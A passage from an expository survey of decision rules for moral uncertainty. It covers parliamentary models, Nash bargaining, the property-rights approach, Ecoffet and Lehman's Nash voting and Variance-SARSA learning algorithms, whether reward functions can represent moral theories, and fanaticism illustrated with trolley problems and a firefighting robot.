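Her favourite theory permits only the pork pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry. Sixty delegates have reason to bargain against the pork, ten against the clams, and nobody objects strongly to the curry. This is a plausible guess, but the procedure doesn't specify how the negotiation must end.

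Other rules for moral uncertainty can be described as parliaments too. Newberry and Ord match them up as follows:

| Rule | Parliamentary procedure |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | The largest party decides everything |
| My favourite option | Delegates approve every option their theory permits, and the most approved option wins |
| MEC | Delegates score every option on a common scale, and the highest total wins |
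| MEC with range normalization | The same, but every delegate must give the worst option 0 and the best option 1 |

In the last three, delegates must vote honestly and may not make deals. Normalization can then be seen as a rule about how delegates may fill in their ballots.

The parliamentary model is still loosely specified. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom says that delegates should not be allowed to blackmail one another, but that he and Ord had not fully specified this and had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the ideal parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

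### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a formula for the bargaining. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. (Ecoffet and Lehman's "Nash voting" is a different method, named after Nash's concept of equilibrium.) It requires a fallback outcome d, which stands for what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The agent considers only options that are at least as good as the fallback on every theory, and chooses the one with the highest value of

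(W₁(a) − W₁(d))^C₁ × (W₂(a) − W₂(d))^C₂ × … × (Wₙ(a) − Wₙ(d))^Cₙ

Each bracket is a theory's gain over the fallback, and the exponent is the agent's credence in that theory. Lotteries between options also count as options. A lottery's score under a theory is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The choice of zero point or units does not affect how the options rank. Adding a constant to a theory's scores raises W(a) and W(d) equally, so the gain stays the same. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number, 10 raised to the power of the credence in deontology, so the order stays the same. Credences have to be exponents because, if they multiplied the gains instead, they would also scale every option's product equally, and the agent's beliefs would not affect the ranking.

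Exponents also solve the theory-counting problem that affects "my favourite theory". If an agent splits a 60% credence between two identical copies of a theory, the two factors combine into one with an exponent of 0.6.

Taking logarithms shows that, unlike MEC, the rule maximizes a credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the theories' gains. The percentage change in each theory's gain therefore determines how much the change matters, so raising a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 100 to 200. An option that leaves one theory with almost no gain therefore does very badly.

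With only two options and two opposed theories, the result is simple. Suppose the fallback gives each theory its worst score. If the agent takes the first theory's favourite with probability q, the gains are proportional to q and 1 − q, and the product

qᵖ × (1 − q)¹⁻ᵖ

is highest when q = p. This is the same lottery as random dictatorship. In the original trolley problem, an agent with 80% credence in utilitarianism would switch with probability 80%, whether the trolley was about to hit two people or two thousand.

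A third option allows a compromise. In the three-option problem with X = 10, the worst scores are −10 on utilitarianism and −4 on deontology. These are the gains over that fallback:

| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Pushing and doing nothing each have a product of zero. If the agent had to pick one option outright, it would switch at every credence in utilitarianism strictly between 0 and 1, even at 99.9%.

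Allowing lotteries makes the rule less rigid. Suppose the agent plans to switch and considers moving 1% of the probability to pushing. That raises utilitarianism's gain from 8 to 8.01, or by an eighth of a percent, and cuts deontology's from 3 to 2.97, or by 1%. The change is worthwhile when p/8 is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above 89%. By a similar calculation, the agent should mix in some chance of doing nothing when p is below 25%, and it always switches when p is between those values.

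The band is close to the 22% to 87% found under range normalization, but the agent behaves differently outside it. With 95% credence in utilitarianism, the agent pushes the man under range normalization, while under the Nash rule it pushes him with a probability of 55% and otherwise switches.

### What happens if there is no deal?

Real negotiators usually know what will happen if talks fail, but moral theories do not literally negotiate, so the designer has to choose the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates: the worst available score on each theory, the random dictatorship lottery, and an option fixed in advance, such as doing nothing. They do not settle on one, but propose judging each by whether it leads to a satisfactory rule overall.

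In the trolley problem with X = 10, the three candidates give very different results:

| Fallback | Agent always switches when p is between | What it does when p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score on each theory | 25% and 89% | Switches |
| Random dictatorship | 43% and 72% | Pushes with probability 43%, otherwise switches |
| Doing nothing | Never | Nothing |

The differences come from bargaining strength, because a party with little to gain from an agreement can hold out for better terms. At 80% credence in utilitarianism, random dictatorship means pushing the man four times out of five, so it already scores −2.8 on utilitarianism. Switching raises that score by only 0.8, but raises deontology's by 2.2, from −3.2 to −1. The bargain therefore shifts towards pushing.

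Doing nothing is the least neutral fallback here, though it sounds the most neutral, because deontology ranks it above every alternative. This makes agreement impossible, so the agent lets ten people die if it has any nonzero credence in deontology, however small. Whether bargaining avoids fanaticism therefore depends partly on the fallback.

The Nash rule requires a choice of fallback where normalization required a choice of spread, and in this example the fallback matters much more. Changing it can remove the switching band altogether, whereas the methods in the previous section, apart from leaving the scores unnormalized, moved the band's edges by only a few percentage points.

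### One decision or all of them at once

The result also depends on how much the parties negotiate over at one time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has two unrelated choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a fixed budget to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which give these scores, in that order:

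| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The donation matters far more than the killing under utilitarianism, and far less under common-sense morality. In a "small-world" model, Jenny bargains over each choice separately. Each choice has two options, and the two theories favour different ones, so with the worst scores as the fallback, the Nash rule selects a coin toss both times. Together, the two tosses have an expected value of 0 under each theory.

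In a "grand-world" model, she bargains over both choices together. She now lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 on each theory. Both sides do much better because each concedes the choice that matters less by its own standards. Bostrom's parliament was meant to allow this kind of logrolling, but it is only possible when several issues are negotiated together.

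The grandest world would include every choice Jenny will ever make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nobody could bargain over all those choices, and that any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for the parliament. They recommend convening it for decisions that are reasonably well defined and have real moral stakes. This advice is practical, but it does not identify the correct grouping.

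In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend their own bargaining theory and suggest grouping decisions so that the options are the plans the agent can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should bargain over the four combinations. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so that grouping is too large. They leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and the answer would affect what the agent does. A machine that could plan further ahead would have more room for compromise than a person with the same credences.

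Small worlds are also a problem for some versions of MEC. If Jenny used narrow normalization on each choice, both theories would have the same spread and opposite preferences, and every option would tie. Broad normalization avoids this and lets her make unrelated choices one at a time without changing the result.

### Is bargaining better than normalization?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash rule mainly with versions of MEC that use structural comparisons, such as range or variance normalization. Both approaches can let a choice count for more when a theory treats it as more important than usual.

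One apparent advantage of bargaining is that it favours compromise. James has a charity budget and is unsure whether to spend it on poverty or animal welfare. Many people in his position feel drawn to splitting the money. If each dollar does as much good as the last, MEC requires giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. With the worst scores as the fallback, the Nash rule splits the budget in proportion to James's credences.

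But the Nash rule ranks splitting the budget no higher than a weighted coin toss that sends all of it to one cause or the other, because the rule depends only on each theory's average score, which is the same under both plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally satisfied with the coin toss. This is a good reason to think that the rule does not capture what attracts people to compromise, although it does not show that splitting the money is a mistake.

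Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regarded this and the small-worlds problem as the main points against bargaining, and its resistance to fanaticism as the best argument for it. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, but in their published article (2024) they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

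Splitting a budget by credence is common in philanthropy. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has divided its giving among several "worldviews". The Nash rule supports splitting by credence only under special conditions.

Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities fighting climate change. If both theories value each extra dollar equally, the Nash rule gives 60% of the money to global health. If the health theory's score instead rises with the square root of its share, it scores a 60% chance of the whole budget the same as a guaranteed 36% of it, which weakens its bargaining position. Global health then gets 50% of the money if the fallback is random dictatorship, and 43% if the fallback is the worst score on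 each theory. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share of resources.

Lloyd instead starts from the proportional split. The agent imagines that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's money and working time equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like, trade with one another, or sign contracts. If they have nothing to gain from trading, as in the banker's case, the proportional split stands.

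Contracts prevent the representatives from working against each other. Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend on three goods and is evenly split between two theories. Each unit spent on X is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, Z is worth the reverse, and Y is worth 9 on both. If each representative buys its favourite, the purchases cancel out and both theories score 0. If they contract to buy only Y, each theory scores 900.

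Representatives can also trade across time, which builds grand-world bargaining into the rule. In another of Lloyd's examples, an agent has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. The first purchase matters more under one theory, and the second matters more under the other. When each representative takes full control of one purchase, both theories' scores rise from 750 to 1,100.

Lloyd settles the terms of trade by having each representative rank all the efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. The representatives then choose the deal whose lowest position in any ranking is highest. This requires only rankings, so it also works for theories that give no distances between options. Lloyd does not use the Nash formula because some theories do not score gambles by their average.

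In *Wheeling and dealing*, Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a closely related proposal, Moral Marketplace Theory, which grew partly out of Plant (2022). They keep the Nash formula but use the proportional split as the fallback, and they leave out the exponents because the shares already reflect the agent's credences. In one of their examples, a donor is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours paying for fertility treatment, and a theory on which creating people is wrong, which favours paying for contraception. Dividing the money would achieve nothing on either view, so the theories' representatives agree to spend all of it on malaria nets, which both theories rank second best.

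Many choices cannot be divided among theories, such as whether to push a man onto a track. For these choices, both proposals use a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it, and the theories' representatives can make contracts before the draw. In the trolley problem with X = 10, an agent following Moral Marketplace Theory always switches when its credence in utilitarianism is between 39% and 81%.

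If no compromise is available, the agent runs the lottery. An agent with 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing a man to his death would have a 10% chance of doing it. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version without the randomness, in which the agent bargains as if the lottery were real but then takes the most probable option, much like Bostrom and Ord's trick. But when two theories directly oppose each other over two options, this agent follows the more credible theory, however much is at stake according to the other.

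Another objection is that the starting intuition, that donations should be split by credence, could reflect a bias. People often divide their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered, so an investor who sees four bond funds and one stock fund may put four-fifths of the money in bonds, while another who sees the reverse may put four-fifths in stocks. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection better, and that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about outcomes. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect luck to even out, but a false moral theory is false in every decision. This weakens the case for treating moral uncertainty like a gamble, but it does not explain why shares should be proportional to credence, which the property-rights approach assumes.

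Lloyd's approach is also very complicated. Lloyd does not want an agent whose credences change after a contract to be bound by views it has abandoned, so the agent must work out what the representatives would have agreed to in all its past decisions if it had always had its present credences and evidence. Lloyd replies that the correct theory may well be complicated and that a simpler rule of thumb could approximate it, but leaves finding one to future work.

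Another objection applies to any rule that ignores units. If a second version of deontology treated every wrong as a hundred times as serious, moving credence to it from the ordinary version would not change the bargain. Lloyd accepts this result because Lloyd thinks comparisons between theories are impossible. That includes the comparison MacAskill and colleagues found easy, between a utilitarianism that counts animals and one that does not. Lloyd argues that a human life may matter less on the version that counts animals, since that version allows harming a human to benefit enough animals.

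Anyone who accepts comparisons between some theories could keep them by merging those theories before bargaining, as Ecoffet and Lehman do before voting. Bargaining would then settle only the disagreements between theories that have no common scale.

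## How are these rules turned into learning algorithms?

The rules described so far choose from a list of options whose scores the agent already knows. A learning agent instead takes many small actions and has to find out during training what each one leads to. Kyle Bogosian suggested in 2017 that AI systems could act under moral uncertainty, but gave no algorithm. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote and tested two. In Nash voting, voters representing the theories compete for control of the agent. Variance-SARSA applies variance normalization to sequences of actions.

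### Judging one step in a sequence

In one version of the trolley problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under deontology, the lie is a small wrong and the push is a much larger one. Under utilitarianism, the lie itself doesn't matter, so it is worth telling only if the push follows. If deontology has enough credence to block the push, lying achieves nothing under either theory.

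The score for an action therefore has to reflect what the agent will really do next, and that depends on all the theories together. Ecoffet and Lehman define each theory's Q-value accordingly:

Qᵢ(s, a) = the average of Wᵢ(s, a, s₁) + γᵢWᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γᵢ²Wᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The later actions a₁, a₂ and so on come from the compromise policy, the single policy the agent follows after combining the theories, rather than from the policy that would be best under theory i alone. This makes the problem circular, because the Q-values and the policy depend on each other. Training therefore adjusts both a little at a time.

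The discount factor γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts on theory i. Ecoffet and Lehman let each theory have its own, but their episodes were short enough to set them all to 1. Unequal discount factors would have caused a problem, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates with an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each further day counts half as much as the one before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each further day counts 90% as much as the one before. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The same calculation gives the same result the next day, so the agent plays again and ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

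Pitis proves that, given some standard axioms of rational choice, no reward based only on the current state and action can combine objectives that discount the future differently. The agent also needs some memory of what it has already done. Moral theories may well disagree about how much the future matters, so a designer could not always combine them with a simple weighted sum of rewards.

### Nash voting

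In Nash voting, each theory has its own subagent, a neural network that learns to maximize total choiceworthiness on that theory. All the subagents start an episode with the same budget. At each time step:

1. Each subagent looks at the state, the credences and its remaining budget, and votes on every available action. A vote can be any number, and a negative vote counts against the action.
2. If a subagent's votes cost more than it has left, the program scales them down to what it can afford. That subagent then has no votes for the rest of the episode.
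3. The program multiplies each subagent's votes by the credence in its theory and adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each subagent pays for its votes out of its budget.

Suppose the agent faces the original trolley problem as a single decision, with 60% credence in utilitarianism and a budget of 1 for each subagent. The utilitarian subagent votes 0.5 for switching and −0.5 for doing nothing, and the deontological one votes the reverse. Switching gets 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and doing nothing gets −0.1, so the agent switches. Because there are no other decisions to vote on, neither subagent has a reason to save any of its budget, however many people are on the track.

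The budget makes the units of a theory's scores irrelevant. Multiplying the scores by ten does not give the theory's subagent more votes or change which voting strategy maximizes the total score.

The example uses an absolute-value cost, where a vote of 2 costs twice as much as a vote of 1. Under a quadratic cost, it would be four times as much, which encourages subagents to spread their votes. Economists who design voting systems generally prefer the quadratic cost. Ecoffet and Lehman found training much more stable with the absolute-value cost and used it for their main results.

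They also considered giving each theory a budget in proportion to its credence, instead of multiplying its votes. With a quadratic cost, this makes the outcome depend on how the designer divides up the theories. At 60% credence, utilitarianism's budget allows a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, while deontology's allows √0.4, or 0.63, so the agent switches. If the designer splits deontology into two variants that agree about the trolley, with 20% credence each, each budget allows √0.2, or 0.45. Their votes total 0.89, so the agent does nothing. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this, as does an absolute-value cost, because half the budget then allows exactly half the votes.

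The subagents train against one another, and the aim is to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no subagent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and any it finds may not be good for all the subagents.

### Variance-SARSA

Variance-SARSA leaves no room for strategy, because the program calculates each theory's votes directly from its Q-values. It builds on Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose subagents each report their Q-values to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. Ecoffet and Lehman add credences and normalization, so that in state s the agent takes the action with the highest value of

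C₁(Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s))/σ₁ + … + Cₙ(Qₙ(s, a) − μₙ(s))/σₙ

Here μᵢ(s) is the mean of theory i's Q-values over the k actions available in state s. The spread σᵢ comes from averaging the variance over all the states the agent visits:

σᵢ² = average over visited states of (1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

In practice they add a millionth to σᵢ² to avoid dividing by zero. The name SARSA stands for the sequence "state, action, reward, state, action" that the agent learns from:

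1. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′.
2. It picks its next action a′ using the formula above. Early in training it picks at random 10% of the time, and this falls to zero by the end.
3. For each theory, the program moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards the target Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′).
4. For each theory, a second network moves its estimate of σᵢ² towards the variance of the Q-values in the current state.

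The target in step 3 uses the action the agent will take next. Q-learning, a more common method, would use the action that theory i ranks highest, as if that theory alone would determine what the agent does. Russell and Zimdars had already found that subagents produce the best overall policy when trained with SARSA but not when trained with Q-learning.

A one-step version of the original trolley problem, with X varying evenly between 1 and 10, shows what the averaging does. The gap between switching and doing nothing is always 1 under deontology and is X − 1 under utilitarianism, which gives spreads of 0.5 and 2.6. Under this broad normalization over the training episodes, a unit of deontological score gets 5.2 times the weight of a utilitarian one, whatever X is in a particular episode. The agent switches to save five people when its credence in utilitarianism is above 57%, and to save ten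 when it is above 37%.

Once the spreads stop changing, the formula is a weighted sum with weights wᵢ = Cᵢ/σᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the agent then learns exactly what it would learn from the single reward w₁W₁ + … + wₙWₙ. A trained variance-voting agent is therefore an MEC agent with a particular choice of scaling factor. The spreads did settle in their experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which the spreads cannot settle.

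Variance-SARSA averages over the states that the agent visits, unlike broad normalization based on a prior. Those states depend on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on its credences. If a designer raises the credence in utilitarianism, the agent may start visiting different states, which may change the exchange rate between the theories.

Designers may well want to change the credences, for example after a new survey. Ecoffet and Lehman make this possible without retraining by giving the networks the credences as an input and drawing new ones at random for each training episode. The network that estimates the spread also takes the credences, since the spread depends on them. The same approach works for the subagents in Nash voting. It allows for new credences in the original theories, but adding a theory would still require more training.

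### From Nash voting to variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman show that the two methods are related: under certain assumptions, Nash voting turns into variance voting if subagents have to vote sincerely. Suppose an episode has n steps with k actions at each step, and every subagent has a budget of nk. Its votes must be a rescaled copy of its Q-values:

Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)) / αᵢ

The subagent chooses only a shift βᵢ(s) for each state and a single scale αᵢ for all states. The proof also assumes a quadratic cost and a fixed sequence of states.

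1. The shift changes the votes for all actions equally, so it has no effect on which action wins. The subagent picks the shift that makes its votes cheapest. For a sum of squares, that is the mean, μᵢ(s).
2. A smaller αᵢ means larger votes and more influence, so the subagent makes αᵢ as small as its budget allows.
3. The squared votes then add up to nk over the episode. Solving for αᵢ² gives the average variance of the Q-values, which is σᵢ².

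For the three-option trolley problem with X = 10, treated as a single decision, the budget is 3 and the votes are:

| | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian subagent | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological subagent | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credences | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching wins because both subagents have to support it. If the utilitarian subagent could vote freely, it would have no reason to give 0.58 to an option competing with its favourite.

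Ecoffet and Lehman call the fixed sequence of states a strong simplifying assumption. The votes normally determine which states the agent reaches, so the proof leaves out much of what the subagents are competing over.

The resulting normalization also depends on the type of cost. Under an absolute-value cost, the shift that minimizes the cost is the median instead of the mean, and the same argument leads to MADAM normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman's main experiments used an absolute-value cost, so the Nash voting they mostly tested is not the version that leads to variance voting.

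### How reliable are the experiments?

The experiments used four small grid worlds: the original trolley problem, the three-option version, the version with the guard, and one with an extra "doomsday" action that harms many people. The networks received the contents of each square, the value of X and the credences. Training followed the same procedure as in the MEC test. Every 500,000 steps, Ecoffet and Lehman mapped the agent's decisions across credences and values of X, which gave 20 maps per run.

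In several Nash voting runs, the map kept changing. This happened in the guard problem, when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, and when the subagents did not know during training which theory they would be up against. In these cases Ecoffet and Lehman used the map they judged to best represent the equilibrium, rather than the final one. They published all 20 maps for each unstable run, so readers can check the choice, but a map selected this way is weak evidence of where the equilibrium lies. When they gave the agent two three-option problems in a row, Nash voting never settled, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

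A quadratic cost made the results worse. In the guard problem, the agent sometimes lied to the guard and then did not push the man, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. In the three-option problem, it sometimes chose the compromise, but Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to unstable training.

Variance voting was unstable only in the guard problem, where its decisions oscillated around an equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman think that gradually reducing the learning rate might fix this.

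It is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from Nash voting itself. The training settings were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" and tuned little, and each variant was run only once, so there is no measure of how much the results vary by chance. The single-decision results are more secure because anyone can work out the subagents' best strategies by hand.

### Later designs

Later researchers have changed different parts of this design. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, object to fixed credences. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot lacks both the time and the computing power to forecast reliably. Szabo and Modgil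 therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism for that action alone.

When credences vary by action, an agent can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores option A at 10 and option B at 8, while deontology scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories rank A higher. If utilitarianism has 10% credence for A but 50% for B, with the rest going to deontology, A's weighted sum is 2.8 and B's is 4.5, so the agent chooses B. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks above another should also be above it in the combined ranking. Szabo and Modgil don't see this as necessarily a flaw. They see it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

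A more serious difficulty is that action-specific credences make the decision depend on the zero point of each scale. Subtracting 9 from both utilitarian scores leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but the sums become 1.9 for A and 0 for B, and the agent chooses A. With one credence per theory, such a shift never changes the decision. A designer using action-specific credences therefore has to justify a zero point as well as a unit.

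Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, replace the budget with a penalty for bidding. Their objectives are ordinary tasks, such as delivering food to several cats in a shelter, not moral theories. Each objective has its own policy, which bids for control of the robot, and the highest bidder acts for a fixed number of steps. Bids reduce a policy's reward, so a high bid is worthwhile only when the policy gains more from control than it loses by bidding. Shabadi and Mallik prove that if only the winner is penalised and bids can go high enough, the policy with the most to gain wins in any equilibrium without random bidding, provided its gain exceeds the others' by a set margin.

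This discourages exaggeration, but it would bring back the problem of units if the objectives were moral theories. The policies bid with their reward, so multiplying a theory's scores by ten would let its policy bid ten times as much. Nash voting avoids this problem because its budgets don't depend on units, but a subagent with no other use for its votes has no reason to save them when little is at stake.

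In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) criticise Ecoffet and Lehman for representing every theory by utilities and handling uncertain outcomes only by averaging. In their own planner, each theory can use its own kind of information, such as a number for utilitarianism or a record of broken duties for deontology. For each way a plan could turn out, the planner checks whether another plan would foreseeably have been less likely to violate a theory. If so, this counts as an objection to the plan, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest probability of facing one.

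Kolker and colleagues' test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live and a 25% chance that Carla dies. The people responsible for the system rank the moral theories instead of giving them credences, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories, but the ranking doesn't show whether their confidence in a theory is 51% or 90%.

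*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes another design, in which a language model replaces human feedback when an already trained agent learns to act ethically.

### Can a reward function stand for a moral theory?

Both of Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithms assume that a reward function can represent a moral theory, an assumption Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Rewards come in degrees, so they can represent how good or bad an action is. Although right and wrong are not matters of degree, an action can count as right if it belongs to the policy that maximizes the moral reward.

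Knoks and Slavkovik's main worry is that a single reward allows for only one kind of moral reason. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to break the promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. A single total does not record that the promise still matters. Knoks and Slavkovik think several reward functions would help, but they criticize a design that ranks the functions in a fixed order, because the relative importance of two moral considerations can change with the situation.

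They do not discuss Ecoffet and Lehman, whose approach avoids part of the criticism. It gives each theory its own reward function and weighs the theories instead of ranking them, so a large stake on one theory can outweigh a small stake on another. A designer can also make the penalty for breaking a promise depend on the state, so that it is smaller when a child is drowning. But the approach still reduces each theory's various reasons to one number, and the designer has to decide in advance how the situation affects those reasons.

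Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, raises the related objection that rewards can only represent theories that can be restated in terms of consequences, and that philosophers dispute whether all theories can be. Ecoffet and Lehman's scores are somewhat more flexible than this suggests because they depend on the action as well as the outcome, so their deontology can penalize causing a death more than failing to prevent one.

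In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture certain tasks. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Any reward that makes all four consistent policies optimal also makes some policies that mix directions optimal. A duty to treat two patients by the same rule, whichever rule it is, has a similar structure.

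The designer can sometimes get around this by adding memory to the state, such as the direction of the last move. Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes a task in a finite environment and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a world as small as the trolley grid, a designer could use it before training to check whether any reward function fits a theory's verdicts.

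Dargasz proposes giving the agent reasons instead of moral rewards. His example is a delivery robot that crosses a bridge where people sometimes fall into the water. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the robot, corrects its mistakes, and the robot learns rules from these corrections, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". It also learns which rule takes priority when two conflict, for example when someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person. The robot can then name the reason for its action, which a total reward does not provide. But its priorities between rules do not depend on context, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed orderings applies too. A robot that always puts rescue first would risk knocking someone off the bridge even when the rescue was unlikely to succeed.

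## When can a theory the agent barely believes take control?

Because MEC is sensitive to stakes, a theory in which the agent has very little credence can control its decision. This problem is called fanaticism, and Jacob Ross first raised it in 2006. Newberry and Ord describe it as the opposite of ignoring the stakes, because the agent gives them too much weight relative to its credences.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even a tiny credence that they can suffer may outweigh everything else in the expected-value sum. Heiyau therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

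### A robot in a burning building

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small firefighting robot. The robot reaches a hallway five minutes ahead of the human firefighters and has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room it can see a collapsed person, who will die unless the robot controls the flames. The left-hand room has four registered residents, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside.

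Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. The robot's version of deontology imposes a near-absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger, so it favours the right room:

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The credences reflect the views of the people the robot serves, almost all of whom favour utilitarianism. MEC gives these totals:

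- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot enters the right room. The rooms differ by 9,000 under deontology and by 1 under utilitarianism, so deontology would determine the robot's choice at any credence in deontology above about 0.011%.

### Defining fanaticism

A theory with little credence can sometimes decide a choice without anything having gone wrong. If two theories with equal credence disagree by equal amounts, it seems reasonable for a third theory with 1% credence to break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a systematic weakness of a rule, in three steps:

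1. A group of theories is a dominant subset if the agent would rank its options the same way using only those theories, while the remaining theories on their own would produce a different ranking.
2. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, there are further theories with a total credence of at most k that would form a dominant subset once added. Here k is a number between 0 and 0.5.
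3. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

In the robot's case, deontology is a dominant subset by itself. Szabo and colleagues prove results for four rules, all of which give each option an overall score and choose the highest:

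| Rule | Overall score of an option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Credence-weighted sum | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Worst score on any theory | Pascalian |
| k-trimmed mean | Credence-weighted sum without the most extreme scores | Fanatical only above k |
| Highest median | Credence-weighted median | Not fanatical for any k |

The proof for MEC constructs a theory whose gaps between options equal a large number m divided by the theory's credence. Multiplying by the credence leaves gaps of m, and m can be made large enough to exceed any difference between the other theories' totals. To outweigh a single opposing theory, a theory with 1% credence needs a gap more than 99 times as large, and one with a credence of one in a million needs a gap about a million times as large. Because MEC sets no limit on gaps, a theory with any nonzero credence can take control.

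Maximin doesn't use credences. A new theory takes control if all its scores are lower than any other theory's, because it then sets the worst score for every option. This can happen even when the gaps between its scores are tiny, so its control comes from low scores rather than high stakes. If the robot's deontology instead scored the left room at 1,000 and the right room at 2,000, it would have no effect under maximin, and the robot would go left.

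### Trimming the extremes

The trimmed mean comes from statistics, where it is used to stop outliers from distorting an average. For each option, the agent sorts the theories by the scores they give that option. It removes theories from the bottom of the list as long as the combined credence of those removed is at most k, does the same at the top, and adds up the rest as in MEC. With k = 0.1, the robot removes deontology from the calculation for both rooms, which leaves only utilitarianism, so it enters the left room.

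In the proof, a group of theories with a total credence of k or less cannot control an agent that otherwise believes a single theory, because trimming removes the whole group. A theory with credence above k survives the trimming and can dominate as it does under MEC. With k = 0.1, for example, deontology has no effect on the robot at 10% credence but decides the choice at 11%.

If the agent trims as much as it can, it is left with the weighted median. An option's median is the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below it. If one theory has more than half the credence, its score is always the median, whatever scores the other theories give.

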